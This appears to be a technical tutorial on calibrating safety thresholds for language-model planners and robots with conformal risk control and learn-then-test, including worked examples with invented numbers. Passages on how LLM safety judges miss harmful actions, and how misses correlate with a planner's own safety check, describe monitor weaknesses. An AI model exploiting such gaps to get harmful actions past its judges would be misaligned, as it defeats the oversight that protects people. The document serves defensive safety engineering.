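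Simulation can label actions that are too dangerous to try for real. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) formally specifies the conditions and effects of every action in a task, so software can classify a plan, without running it, as infeasible, feasible but unsafe, or safe. The simulator has to check every step. Farag and colleagues point out that some benchmarks check only the final state, which would miss a robot that held a towel over a lit burner and then put it back on its hook. A simulator also detects only the hazards built into it.

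Where no simulator exists, people can review recorded action proposals. For CORA, Feng and colleagues showed annotators the user's goal, the current screen and the proposed tap or text, but nothing that happened later. A safeguard has the same information available at decision time.

Human review is slow, so many projects use a language model as the judge. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) sensibly uses fixed rules for violations that software can verify and a model for those that need interpretation. It excludes a run from its unsafe-action rate if the judge cannot resolve it and no violation has been found. Excluding such runs from calibration would be risky because they may be the most dangerous ones.

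Model judges often agree well with people. In *DailySafe* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 matched manual safety labels in 269 of 300 conversations. But agreement is a weak test when harm is rare. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a judge that labels every action safe agrees with people 99.9% of the time.

The share of harms a judge misses matters more. *Claw-Eval* (2026) compared a judge running on Gemini 3 Flash with a grader that included fixed rules. The judge missed 12 of 27 safety violations (44%), even though it had the full transcript and the grader's source code. Adding the system's audit logs did not help. Other judges err in the opposite direction. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), people checked an older Claude model's labels for 855 responses and found 112 false alarms and only two missed violations.

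The judge's instructions can also affect the direction of its errors. Two of the three prompts for CORA's automated judge instruct it to answer "NO", meaning not harmful, when the evidence is insufficient. This reduces needless blocking but is the wrong default for labels meant to support a bound on harm.

### Correcting for missed harms

Label errors enter the guarantee directly, because calibration bounds the average of the labelled loss. *Catching One in Five* (2026), about judges of customer-transaction agents, argues that a judge's measured miss rate should correct the reported results and not merely appear beside them. For executed harm the correction is simple. If the judge misses a share m of the harmful actions that the planner executes, then

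labelled risk ≥ (1 − m) × true risk,

since any false alarms only increase the left side. Calibrating the labelled risk to α therefore bounds the true risk by α/(1 − m). To keep the true risk within α, the engineer should calibrate to (1 − m)α instead. For a severity-weighted loss, m has to be the share of total severity that the judge misses.

With the 44% miss rate from *Claw-Eval*, a nominal budget of 1% allows a true risk of 1.8%, so keeping the true risk at 1% requires a budget of 0.56%. Because that estimate rests on only 27 violations, a safer choice is to use an upper 95% confidence limit on the miss rate m, which is about 62% and lowers the budget to 0.38%. The guarantee then has an additional 5% chance of failing, because m could be higher than that limit.

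A bigger danger is that the judge's miss rate, m, may be higher for executed harmful actions than for harmful actions in general. Suppose a judge misses 44 of 100 harmful actions, and the planner's own safety check stops 50 of the 56 that the judge would have caught. Of the 50 harmful actions that remain, the judge misses 44, or 88%. A nominal 1% budget would then allow a true risk of more than 8%. This is most likely when the judge and the safety check use the same model and so miss the same kinds of harm. The engineer should measure m on harmful actions that pass the check.

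One way to collect enough errors is to plant them. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) put errors into 416 correct runs of a medical-records agent and tested six judges. Judges that saw only the final answer could not detect errors that left it unchanged, and they flagged 56% of the correct runs. Judges combined with a rule-based checker that had the full patient record caught 97% of the planted errors.

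A fuller correction also subtracts false alarms. If the judge wrongly flags a share f of safe cases and reports a harm rate of p, the estimated true rate is

(p − f)/(1 − m − f).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) takes this formula from medical screening and adds a confidence interval. The formula works well for common outcomes, but for rare ones it is sensitive to small errors in f. With m = 44%, f = 1% and a reported rate of 1.5%, the estimate is 0.9%. It would be 2.7% if f were zero, and zero if f were 1.5%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) finds that such errors distort the estimate more when the judge is weak. For a safety budget, it is better to raise the estimate to account for misses but not lower it to account for false alarms.

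Flipping calibration labels at random makes a system more cautious, because most labels are "correct" and so most flips create false errors. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) flipped 10% of labels. The share of questions that the system answered fell from 85% to 8.5%, and violations of the risk limit fell to zero. *SCOPE* (2026) found the same pattern with up to 20% of labels flipped. A judge that systematically overlooks one kind of harm makes the system less cautious instead.

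### A safe fallback

If no setting meets the budget α on the calibration data, conformal risk control returns the most cautious setting, which must therefore meet the budget. In their proof, Angelopoulos and colleagues assume that its loss is at most α in every case, not just on average. If the loss is either 0 or 1 and α is below 1, the most cautious setting must never cause any harm counted in the loss.

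Refusing to put a metal bowl in the microwave easily meets this condition. Stopping may not meet it for a robot holding a pan of hot oil above someone's hands, or for a vehicle in moving traffic. If stopping in a lane leads to a crash in 2% of cases, a method that falls back on stopping cannot guarantee a risk of at most 1%. Monotonicity may also fail, since a more cautious vehicle would stop more often and could therefore crash more often.

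Learn then test returns no setting when it can't certify any. This warns the engineer before deployment, but a robot already holding a hot pan still has to do something. The engineer has to design a fallback, such as putting the pan on a heatproof surface or steering a vehicle to the side of the road. The fallback's outcomes also need harm labels.

Refusal can also cause harm when the instruction is urgent. If someone having an asthma attack asks a robot for an inhaler and the robot refuses, the executed-harm loss is zero. A loss that included the harm of doing nothing would be above zero, and the robot at its most cautious setting might then have to fetch the inhaler and call for help.

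## Conformal risk control of the average loss

Conformal risk control turns the choice of λ into a short sum. For each calibration case i, the engineer works out L_i(λ), the loss that the case would have at each value of λ. The average of these n curves is R̂(λ). The method of Angelopoulos and colleagues takes the smallest λ, meaning the least cautious one, that satisfies

n/(n+1) · R̂(λ) + B/(n+1) ≤ α.

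If no setting satisfies this condition, the method uses the most cautious one, λ_max. The condition is easier to use when multiplied by n + 1, which requires the calibration losses at λ to sum to at most (n+1)α − B. B is subtracted because the loss of the new case is unknown and could be as large as B.

Writing λ̂ for the chosen setting, the guarantee is

E[L_{n+1}(λ̂)] ≤ α.

Like the coverage guarantee, this is an average over the draw of the calibration set as well as the new case.

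### A planner with a 1% budget

Suppose a planner proposes one action per instruction and a separate model gives each proposal a risk score r between 0 and 1. The planner executes the proposal if r is below 1 − λ. Otherwise it asks, escalates or refuses. The loss is the harm caused by the executed action, with upper bound B = 1. As with coverage, the guarantee holds even if the scores are poor.

With 999 labelled cases and a budget of 1%, the calibration losses may add up to at most 1,000 × 0.01 − 1 = 9. At most nine calibration cases may therefore end in an executed harm. Invented results might look like this:

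| λ | Executes if r is below | Actions executed | Harmful executions | (Harmful executions + 1) / 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 999 | 40 | 4.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 930 | 18 | 1.9% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 850 | 10 | 1.1% |
| **0.72** | **0.28** | **838** | **9** | **1.0%** |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 610 | 3 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1% |

To find the threshold, the engineer sorts the 40 harmful proposals by risk score, from lowest to highest. The tenth has a score of 0.28, and λ = 0.72 is the first setting that stops the planner from executing it. The planner then executes 838 of the 999 proposals. Harm per executed action in the calibration data is 9/838, or 1.07%, which is slightly over 1% because the budget limits harm per instruction rather than per executed action.

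With 1,000 cases, the allowance for the unseen case makes little difference. Limiting the average loss on those cases to 1% would allow ten harmful executions, and conformal risk control would allow nine. With 100 cases, the simple limit would allow one and conformal risk control would allow none.

### Why the guarantee holds

Besides exchangeability, the proof relies on the conditions already placed on the loss, which never exceeds B, never rises with λ, and is at most α in every case at λ_max. It also requires the engineer to fix the planner, the risk score and the loss before looking at the calibration data. Finally, the loss must be right-continuous in λ, meaning that where it jumps down, it already has the lower value at the jump. This is why the planner above holds back when r equals 1 − λ exactly.

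The argument compares the real threshold with one that nobody could compute in practice.

1. Imagine knowing the new case's loss curve too. Let λ* be the smallest setting at which the average of all n+1 curves is at most α. There is one, because every loss is at most α at λ_max.
2. λ* depends on which n+1 cases there are but not on their order. By exchangeability, the new case is equally likely to be any of them. Its expected loss at λ* is therefore the average of the n+1 losses, which is at most α.
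3. The real rule puts B in place of the unknown loss. Since that loss is at most B, any λ that passes the real test also passes the imaginary one. So λ̂ ≥ λ*, and this is also true if nothing passes and λ̂ = λ_max.
4. Losses never rise with λ, so L_{n+1}(λ̂) ≤ L_{n+1}(λ*). Taking expectations gives E[L_{n+1}(λ̂)] ≤ α.

Only the fourth step needs the loss to be monotone.

Coverage is a special case of conformal risk control. Let λ be the cut-off on the nonconformity score s, and let the loss be 1 if the correct action has s > λ and 0 otherwise. In the ten-case example with α = 0.2, the losses can total at most 11 × 0.2 − 1 = 1.2, which allows one miss. The smallest cut-off with only one calibration score above it is 0.65, the same value that conformal prediction gave.

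When the loss is 0 or 1, controlling executed harm is also a coverage problem. If every harmless proposal gets a score of 0 and every harmful one a score of 1 − r, the planner executes a harmful proposal exactly when its score is above λ. Calibration is then ordinary conformal prediction with labels that record harm instead of intent. The more general method of conformal risk control is needed for losses with values in between, such as severity weights and capped violations.

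### How close the risk comes to the budget

A method could meet a risk budget by being far too cautious, but this one usually isn't. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected loss is also at least

α − 2B/(n+1)

if the cases are independent draws, the losses are never negative, and no particular value of λ has a positive chance of being a jump point. The bound also presumes that the least cautious setting would break the budget, because a planner that rarely does harm even when it always acts will simply stay below α. In the example above, the expected risk is between 0.8% and 1%. The factor of 2 is the best possible for monotone losses in general, though for coverage the gap is only half as large.

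"Conformal Risk Control" reports an experiment in which a model marked polyps in medical images, and the loss was the share of polyp pixels it missed. With 1,000 calibration images and a 10% limit on the expected loss, the average loss over 1,000 random splits of the data was 9.87%. The standard deviation across splits was 1.14 percentage points, so many single splits must have ended above 10%.

The planner's long-run risk would vary in the same way. If the cases are independent, the risk scores are all different and the sample contains at least ten harmful proposals, this risk follows a Beta distribution with a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. About 46% of calibration sets would produce a planner with a long-run risk above 1%, and about 7% would produce one above 1.5%. An engineer who will calibrate once and then ship the robot may want a limit on the chance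 that the risk is too high, which the learn then test method provides.

### How many cases a budget needs

Even if no calibration case causes any loss, the rule still sets aside B for the new one. It can only pass if B/(n+1) ≤ α, or

n ≥ B/α − 1.

With fewer cases, the method returns λ_max and the planner never acts. The guarantee is then true but useless.

Severity weights raise this minimum. Suppose a ruined microwave counts as 1, a fire as 5 and a serious injury as 100, and the budget is 0.01 or 0.001 ruined microwaves per instruction. B is the worst outcome that the planner could cause:

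| Worst possible outcome | B | Cases needed for α = 0.01 | Cases needed for α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruined microwave | 1 | 99 | 999 |
| Fire | 5 | 499 | 4,999 |
| Serious injury | 100 | 9,999 | 99,999 |

Only the ratio B/α matters, so dividing all the severities and the budget by 100 would not save any data.

With the minimum of 99 cases for a 1% budget, λ must be high enough to hold back every harmful proposal in the sample, including the one with the lowest risk score. If that score is very low, this single proposal could stop the planner from doing almost anything. To tolerate k harms of the maximum size, the engineer needs (k+1)B/α − 1 cases, which is 999 for the nine harms in the example.

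A tighter bound on the worst-case loss can reduce the number of cases required. Bai and Ramdas (2026), in *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure*, describe a variant due to Yeh and colleagues that replaces B with U(λ), the largest loss any case could have at setting λ. Suppose a kitchen robot's hardware locks the hob and the oven whenever λ is 0.5 or more, and the worst remaining outcome is a ruined microwave. For those settings U is 1 instead of 5, and 99 cases are enough instead of 499. But U has to hold for every possible case, so the lower value needs a justification like the physical lock, not just a record of no fires so far.

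### When a larger prediction set means less harm, or more

Executed harm is monotone for a planner that compares a risk score with a threshold, but not for every planner. Take one that acts only when its prediction set has exactly one member, stops when the set is empty and asks when it has several. Someone tells it to put the metal bowl in the microwave. The model gives that action a score of 0.62 and gives "leave the metal bowl on the counter" 0.25. If the cut-off on the scores is 1 − λ, then:

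| λ | Prediction set | Planner | Executed harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.38 | empty | stops | 0 |
| 0.38 to just under 0.75 | microwave | acts | 1 |
| 0.75 and above | microwave, counter | asks | 0 |

Harm rises and then falls as the set grows. Reversing the direction of λ does not make the loss monotone, because the sequence 0, 1, 0 is the same backwards. The standard method would return λ = 0, where every set is empty and the planner does nothing. The guarantee does not cover starting the search at a higher λ, where the planner does something useful, if the loss can still rise within the range searched.

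Always including the top-scoring action in the set fixes this, because the set then starts with one member and only grows. As it grows, the planner switches from acting to asking, so executed harm can only change from 1 to 0.

The fix relies on counting a question as harmless. Suppose the loss also includes harm that follows from the person's answer. A person wants to microwave a metal bowl but says only "the bowl", and there is a plastic bowl beside it. At a low λ, the planner microwaves the plastic bowl, which is safe. At a higher λ, it asks which bowl to use, the person picks the metal one, and the loss rises to 1. To prevent this, the planner would also have to remove hazardous options before asking.

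*NL2RCtrl* (Bayat and Jungers, 2026), a system for controlling vehicles, uses a language model to translate a written requirement into linear temporal logic, a formal language for rules such as "always avoid the red area and eventually reach the blue one". The system queries the model several times, groups translations that mean the same thing, and ranks the groups by how often they occur. It then builds a controller that satisfies the top k translations at once. A larger k is more cautious because the controller obeys more readings of the instruction. The loss is 1 if the system issues a controller even though the combined rules do not guarantee what the user meant.

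Building the controller can fail, for example because the rules contradict each other or the computation breaks down. A breakdown could happen at k = 3 and not at k = 4, and the loss might then rise from 0 to 1. To prevent this, if the system cannot build a controller for some k, Bayat and Jungers make it decline at every larger k too, even where it could have built one, so the loss never rises as k increases. They bound the probability that the system issues a controller that violates the requirement. The share of issued controllers that violate it can be higher.

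### What goes wrong without monotonicity

Angelopoulos and colleagues use an artificial loss to show how the risk can approach B when the loss is not monotone. At every setting except the last, each case has a loss of 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of its loss at the other settings. The last setting always has a loss of 0. All the earlier settings have the same expected loss, p, but the method stops at the first one whose average loss on the calibration data is low enough by chance.

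If there are m bad settings and each one passes by luck with probability q, the true risk is

p · (1 − (1 − q)^m),

as *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* derives. Take nine calibration cases, a budget of 20% and p = 0.5. A setting passes if it causes at most one harm in nine cases, which happens about 2% of the time. With 10 bad settings the risk is 9%, within the budget. With 100 it is 43%, and with 1,000 it is almost 50%. Moving p towards 1 and adding more settings brings the risk as close to B as one likes.

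More calibration data also helps. With 99 cases instead of nine, the chance that a bad setting passes is less than one in a billion, so even among 1,000 settings, a bad one would be very unlikely to pass.

Thresholds on a risk score are very different from this, because neighbouring thresholds treat nearly every case the same way. An engineer would come closer to this situation by trying 1,000 differently worded safety prompts, none of them reliably more cautious than the others, and keeping the first that meets the budget.

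### Counting each case at its worst

In symbols, the simplest repair, which counts each case at its worst from λ onwards, uses the loss

L̃_i(λ) = sup over λ′ ≥ λ of L_i(λ′).

The new loss is monotone and never smaller than the original loss, so applying conformal risk control to it keeps the original risk within α. For the metal bowl, the loss sequence 0, 1, 0 becomes 1, 1, 0.

Using the repaired loss makes the planner more cautious. Suppose that at some setting the planner carries out a harmful action in six of 999 calibration cases, within the limit of nine. In eight other cases its prediction set is empty, but at a higher λ the set would contain only a harmful action. The repaired loss counts all 14 cases, which is over the limit, so the engineer has to choose a setting at which the planner asks more often.

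*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* measured this trade-off on an object detector, using a loss that combined missed objects with a penalty for reporting too many. With 2,500 calibration images and a risk budget of 0.33, the standard method reported an average of 5.1 objects per image, and its measured risk exceeded the budget in about 48% of random splits. Repairing each loss cut this to about 2% but raised the average number of reported objects to 12.6 per image. The standard method's average risk was close to 0.33, so much of the 48% is the scatter expected from any method that controls only an average.

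Making the average curve R̂ monotone, instead of each case's curve, is usually less conservative. Different cases have their worst losses at different settings, so the average of their worst losses is usually higher than the worst average. For a planner, this means starting at the most cautious setting, moving towards bolder ones and stopping before the average loss first exceeds the budget. For this method, Angelopoulos and colleagues could prove only that the risk is at most the budget in the limit of an infinitely large calibration set.

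Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conformal Policy Control* that, with finite data, the risk is at most α + Kε. K limits how fast the loss can change with λ, and ε is the average change in the chosen λ when one calibration case replaces another. They tested their method on medical answers by filtering out doubtful claims, with the share of false claims among those kept as the loss. The method stayed within the budget and kept at least as many true claims as repairing each loss did, and often many more.

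This theorem does not help with executed harm, which jumps from 1 to 0 at a single λ and so has no finite K. Prinster and colleagues avoid this problem by adjusting how the agent chooses actions rather than the loss. They start with an old policy whose risk is known to be within budget and a new one that performs better but is untested. They use a limit β to cap how much more likely the new policy can make any action than the old policy did, then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. Increasing β moves the agent from the old policy toward the new one.

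Records from the old policy, reweighted for the difference in action probabilities, then determine β. The loss may jump because only the action probabilities have to change smoothly, which the cap ensures. The risk can still exceed α by an amount that depends on how stable β is when one calibration case changes.

An engineer could use this to upgrade a household robot's planner without first letting the new planner act freely. The old planner would have to choose its actions with some randomness, and the engineer would need to know the probability of each action under both planners. The exact weights take too much computation in practice, so Prinster and colleagues approximate them, but their theorem does not cover the approximation.

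### Stability instead of monotonicity

According to Angelopoulos, the proof for monotone losses has two parts. Monotonicity makes the method stable, and stability controls the risk. Stability from other sources would also control the risk.

Stability compares two average losses over the same n+1 cases. The first uses, for each case, a threshold chosen from the other n. The second uses one threshold chosen from all n+1. A method is β-stable if the first average exceeds the second by at most β in expectation. (This β is unrelated to the cap on action probabilities.) If the threshold chosen from all n+1 cases has a risk of at most α − β, then the threshold chosen from n cases has a risk of at most α. For monotone losses β is zero, which gives the original theorem.

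A planner would need this for a limit on harm per action, since extra caution can raise that rate. For the corresponding loss, Angelopoulos proves that the rate exceeds α by at most

2 · max(α, 1 − α) · E[K] / (n+1).

Here K is the largest number of places the threshold moves in the ranking of cases by confidence when one case is removed. In an image-classification test with 1,000 calibration cases and a 10% limit on errors, estimating β directly by resampling gave 0.006. The uncorrected method was already very close to its target.

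A 1% limit on harm is much harder to meet, because an excess of 0.6 percentage points is small relative to a 10% limit but more than half of a 1% limit. The bound can also be much looser than the direct estimate. If one in 20 borderline proposals is harmful, leaving out one harmful case makes room for roughly 25 more borderline actions, so K is about 25. With 999 cases, the bound then allows an excess of about 5 percentage points, which is five times the limit. Estimating β by resampling would probably give a smaller correction, but no proof yet covers that estimate. The planner can reduce the excess by using a risk score that sharply separates harmful from safe actions, because the threshold then moves less.

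### The price of searching a list of settings

An analysis from April 2026, *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, makes no assumption about stability. It treats calibration as a search through m settings, any of which may look better than it is. If the cases are independent draws, the risk of the standard method is at most α + D, where

D = B · √(log(2m) / 2n) + B / (2√(2n · log(2m))).

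Choosing the threshold with a budget of α − D instead of α brings the risk down to α. The method also has a weaker requirement for its fallback, the most cautious setting, which must meet the reduced budget on average but may have larger losses in individual cases. This suits a vehicle whose emergency stop occasionally causes a collision.

The correction D is large relative to a strict safety budget. With B = 1 and 100 settings, D is 5.6 percentage points for 1,000 cases and 1.8 for 10,000. A planner with a 1% budget could not act at all until D fell below 1%, which takes about 32,000 cases, or about 20,000 if the list is cut to 10 settings. With a monotone loss, a planner with the same budget needs only 99 cases.

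The paper also proves that the standard selection rule cannot, in general, avoid an excess that shrinks only as √(log m / n). It offers tighter corrections for low-variance losses, which should help when harm is rare. When D was subtracted for the object detector, the risk exceeded the budget in only about 1% of splits, and the detector reported 8.7 objects per image, fewer than when each loss was repaired. But the budget there was 0.33. For a planner with a budget of 1%, designing the decision rule so that its loss is monotone makes far more sense.

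### Using up the leftover budget

Conformal risk control usually leaves some of its budget unused, because the new case rarely has the maximum loss B. In October 2026, Bai and Ramdas found a way to use the rest without weakening the guarantee. Their theory uses e-values, which are non-negative statistics whose average is at most 1 under the hypothesis they test. A method's loss divided by its budget is an e-value. If its average is below 1, a less cautious choice could still stay within the budget.

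For each possible new case, the procedure does the following:

1. Add the possible case to the calibration set, making n+1 cases.
2. Leave each one out in turn, calibrate on the rest and add up the n+1 losses on the cases left out.
3. Subtract this total from (n+1)α to get the unused budget, and divide it equally among the n+1 cases.

The planner may then lower λ as long as the loss on each possible new case rises by no more than that case's share. Whatever the calibration data, the planner is never more cautious than under ordinary conformal risk control, and the engineer can repeat the procedure to make it slightly less cautious each time.

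Bai and Ramdas tested it on an image classifier that could answer with one class, a group of five or all 100. With only 50 calibration images and a risk limit of 15%, 500 rounds raised the average risk from 14.2% to 15.0% and reduced the average answer size from 10.8 classes to 8.9. Nearly all of the reduction came in the first 50 rounds.

The loss still has to be monotone, so this does not help the planner that acts only on one-member sets. It also does little for a simple limit on executed harm, because each case's share of the unused budget is at most α, while letting one more harmful proposal through raises that case's loss by 1. λ therefore does not change unless the planner can act at random on some fraction of borderline proposals.

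A robot whose λ is the distance it keeps from people benefits more, because its capped violation changes gradually with λ. The engineer would have to check every possible size of violation, not just those in the calibration data. The gain is also limited by how far the risk was initially below the budget. Where the 2B/(n+1) bound applies, this gap is at most 4% of B with 50 cases and 0.2% with 999, so the method is most useful when labelled cases are scarce.

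## Learn then test for several thresholds and several risks

With a 1% budget and 999 calibration cases, conformal risk control leaves about a 46% chance that a planner's long-run risk is above 1%. Learn then test lets the engineer choose that chance in advance. It also works with losses that rise and fall as λ changes, and it can enforce several budgets at once. But it needs more calibration cases, and it sometimes certifies no setting.

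### A hypothesis for every setting

In *Learn then Test*, Angelopoulos and colleagues treat calibration as a series of hypothesis tests. Before looking at the calibration data, the engineer lists the candidate settings λ_1, …, λ_N. For each one, the hypothesis to test is that the setting is unsafe:

H_j: R(λ_j) > α.

The method then uses the calibration data to compute a p-value for each hypothesis. If a setting is unsafe, the chance that its p-value is u or less is at most u, so a small p-value is evidence that the setting is within budget. The method rejects the hypotheses with small enough p-values and returns the matching settings as the certified set.

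The difficulty is that every extra test is another chance to make a mistake. If 50 settings are all unsafe and each has an independent 1% chance of passing, at least one passes about 39% of the time, according to Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection*. Learn then test therefore controls the family-wise error rate, the probability that at least one unsafe setting passes. Keeping this rate at or below δ gives the guarantee

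P(R(λ) ≤ α for every certified λ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The probability is over the draw of the calibration set, whose cases must be drawn independently from the distribution the planner will face. Because the guarantee holds for all certified settings at once, the engineer can use the same calibration data to find and deploy the setting under which the planner asks the fewest questions.

### An average or a high probability

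Suppose 100 engineers each calibrate a robot on their own data, with a risk limit of 1%. Conformal risk control keeps the expected risk of each robot at or below 1%, but almost half of the robots may have a long-run risk above that. With learn then test and δ = 5%, on average at most five robots should have a long-run risk above 1%. The guarantee does not limit how far above 1% those robots are.

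An engineer can convert either guarantee into the other by setting a stricter budget. If the learn then test guarantee holds with budget α and failure probability δ, the expected risk is at most α + δB, as long as the planner does something harmless when no setting passes. For a loss of 0 or 1, setting both α and δ to 0.5% keeps the expected risk within 1%. In the other direction, Markov's inequality implies that conformal risk control with a budget of 0.05% leaves at most a 5% chance of a risk above 1%, but this budget needs at least 1,999 cases.

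δ bounds the probability that the test certifies an unsafe planner, which is easy to confuse with the probability that a certified planner is unsafe. If a company tests 20 unsafe planners at δ = 5%, with new data for each, it may well certify one of them, and the probability that this certified planner is unsafe is 100%, not 5%.

### From failures to a p-value

For losses between 0 and 1, Angelopoulos and colleagues use the Hoeffding-Bentkus p-value, which is the smaller of two bounds:

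p = min{ exp(−n · h(min(R̂, α), α)), e · P(Bin(n, α) ≤ ⌈nR̂⌉) },

where h(a, b) = a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

R̂ is the average loss on the n calibration cases, and h measures how far apart two failure rates are. Bin(n, α) is the number of failures in n independent cases that each fail with probability α, and e is about 2.718.

Suppose a planner fails in 30 of 1,000 cases and the budget is 5%. Then h(0.03, 0.05) is about 0.00488, and the Hoeffding part is exp(−4.88), or about 0.0076. The chance of 30 or fewer failures at a true rate of 5% is about 0.0013, so the Bentkus part is e times that, or 0.0035. The p-value is the smaller of the two, 0.0035.

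The minimum of R̂ and α in the first part matters when the planner's observed failure rate exceeds α. With 80 failures, R̂ is 8%, and h(0.08, 0.05) is again well above zero because the two rates are far apart. Without the minimum, the formula would give 0.0003, which would look like strong evidence that a planner over its budget is safe. The minimum replaces 0.08 with 0.05, so the first part becomes exp(0) = 1.

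When every loss is either 0 or 1, the engineer can drop the factor e and use the exact binomial probability, which is 0.0013 in the example. Farzaneh and Simeone also give a cruder bound, exp(−2n(α − R̂)²), which is 0.45 on the same data, too large to certify the planner at any sensible δ.

### Dividing up the failure probability

With N candidate settings, the Bonferroni correction certifies each setting whose p-value is at most δ/N. The chance that any unsafe setting passes is then at most N × δ/N = δ, regardless of how the p-values depend on one another. For 100 settings and δ = 5%, the cut-off is 0.0005. The planner with 30 failures would pass as the only candidate but not as one of 100.

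Fixed-sequence testing avoids this division. The engineer orders the settings from most to least likely to be safe before seeing the calibration data. The procedure tests each setting in turn at the full δ and stops at the first one that fails. It can certify an unsafe setting only if it certifies the earliest unsafe one in the order, and the chance of that is at most δ, regardless of the number of settings.

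For a planner that compares a risk score with a threshold, the natural order runs from the most cautious λ to the least. The invented planner with 999 cases and a 1% budget had these results, now with exact binomial p-values:

| λ | Actions executed | Harmful executions | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.00004 |
| 0.9 | 610 | 3 | 0.010 |
| 0.72 | 838 | 9 | 0.46 |
| 0.7 | 850 | 10 | 0.58 |

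Conformal risk control chose λ = 0.72, where the p-value is 0.46. The chance of a long-run risk above 1% is also 0.46, because both equal the probability of nine or fewer failures in 999 cases when the failure rate is 1%.

With δ = 5%, fixed-sequence testing moves down from λ = 1 and passes every setting with at most four harmful executions, since four give a p-value of 0.029. It stops at five, which give 0.067. Bonferroni over 100 settings would allow only one harmful execution. The planner from fixed-sequence testing would execute between 610 and 838 of the 999 proposals. Its long-run risk would average about 0.5%, because an engineer who wants to be fairly sure of staying below 1% has to aim well below it.

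The procedure stops at the first failure, so the order in which settings are tested matters. If an unsafe setting comes early, or a safe one fails its test by chance, the procedure never reaches the good settings after it. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore also allow several starting points, each with an equal share of δ.

Graphical testing is more flexible. It represents the settings as points in a network, and each point has a share of δ. The procedure works as follows:

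1. Certify any setting whose p-value is no larger than its share.
2. Pass that share along the arrows to the settings not yet certified, in proportions that the engineer fixed beforehand.
3. Redraw the arrows to bypass the certified setting, and repeat until no setting passes.

Suppose two settings have p-values of 0.01 and 0.04, and each starts with a share of 0.025. Bonferroni certifies only the first. In a graphical test, the first setting passes its 0.025 to the second, which now has 0.05 and is certified too. Fixed-sequence testing is the special case where the first setting starts with all of δ and each setting has one arrow to the next.

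Angelopoulos and colleagues used graphical tests on an image classifier with two thresholds, one for rejecting unfamiliar images and one for the size of the prediction set. With δ = 10%, at least one risk exceeded its limit in about 10% of random data splits, which is about the most that δ allows. With a Bonferroni correction, the failure rate is usually much lower than δ, so the chosen thresholds are more cautious than necessary.

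### Losses that rise and fall

Conformal risk control needs a monotone loss because its proof compares losses at two different settings. Learn then test does not need one because it tests the risk of each setting with a separate p-value, which is valid regardless of the losses at other settings.

For the planner that acts only on one-member prediction sets, standard conformal risk control would choose the setting where every set is empty. Learn then test can instead start with sets so large that the planner always asks, and shrink them until a test fails. With probability at least 1 − δ, it certifies no setting with too many harmful actions.

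The test for harm per executed action uses only the cases in which the planner acted, so it has a smaller sample and gives weaker evidence. In the table above, three of the 610 actions at λ = 0.9 were harmful, a rate of 0.5%. The p-value against a limit of 1% per action is 0.14, so this setting fails the test, although it passes the one for harm per instruction.

Learn then test is also safer for searching a long list of unrelated settings. In the earlier example with nine calibration cases, a 20% budget and 1,000 bad settings, conformal risk control let the risk rise to almost 50%. Learn then test at δ = 5% would certify none of these settings, because even zero failures in nine cases gives a p-value of 0.8⁹, or about 0.13.

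### Several budgets at once

A planner that refuses everything meets any limit on harm, so an engineer usually wants a second limit, for example on false refusals or on the help rate. A setting is then unsafe if it breaks any of the limits. To test a setting, the engineer computes one p-value per risk and takes the largest.

Using the largest p-value as the combined p-value requires no correction for the number of risks. If a setting breaks at least one budget, the largest p-value can be small only if the p-value for that broken budget is small, and the chance of this is already limited. Suppose a setting has p-values of 0.010 for harm and 0.04 for false refusals. The combined p-value is 0.04, which passes at δ = 5%. A setting with 0.0001 and 0.2 does not pass, because strong evidence about harm cannot make up for weak evidence about refusals. RCIP, a robot planner with separate limits on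 mistakes and requests for help, relies on this kind of test.

Each added budget makes a good setting less likely to pass. If a setting has an 80% chance of passing each of two independent tests, it has only a 64% chance of passing both.

Leaving a risk out can be worse. Farzaneh and Simeone chose among settings for a wireless network that had to limit the delays of two classes of user. When they tested only the first delay, the chosen setting broke the limit on the second in 83 of 100 calibration splits. When they tested only the second, the chosen setting broke the limit on the first in 87. Testing both kept both delays under control.

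Angelopoulos and colleagues controlled three risks with three thresholds in an object detector. The risks were missed objects, inaccurate outlines and wrong labels. They tested 6,250 combinations of thresholds on 3,000 calibration images and kept all three risks within their limits. Two of the risks ended up well below their limits because the researchers first looked for the certified combinations with the smallest label sets, then chose among those to make these two risks as low as they could.

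### How many cases without a failure

The smallest useful calibration set is one in which nothing goes wrong. If a setting's true harm rate is above α, the chance of n harmless cases in a row is less than (1 − α)ⁿ. This number is the p-value, and the Hoeffding-Bentkus formula gives the same value when R̂ is zero. With N settings under Bonferroni, it must be at most δ/N, so

n ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − α).

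For δ = 5%, the minimum numbers of cases are:

| Guarantee | α = 1% | α = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control, on average | 99 | 999 |
| Learn then test, one setting | 299 | 2,995 |
| Learn then test, 100 settings with Bonferroni | 757 | 7,598 |

Fixed-sequence testing needs only 299 cases for a 1% risk budget, however many settings there are. The cruder bound from Farzaneh and Simeone would require 14,979 cases for a single setting.

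The amount of data required grows slowly as δ shrinks, because δ enters through a logarithm. Reducing δ from 5% to 0.1% raises the requirement for one setting from 299 samples to 688. But dividing α by ten takes about ten times as much data.

These minimums are optimistic, because a safe planner can still fail the test on an unlucky calibration set. A planner with a true harm rate of 0.5%, half the budget, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 cases without harm. With 999 cases and up to four harmful ones allowed, its chance of passing is still only 44%.

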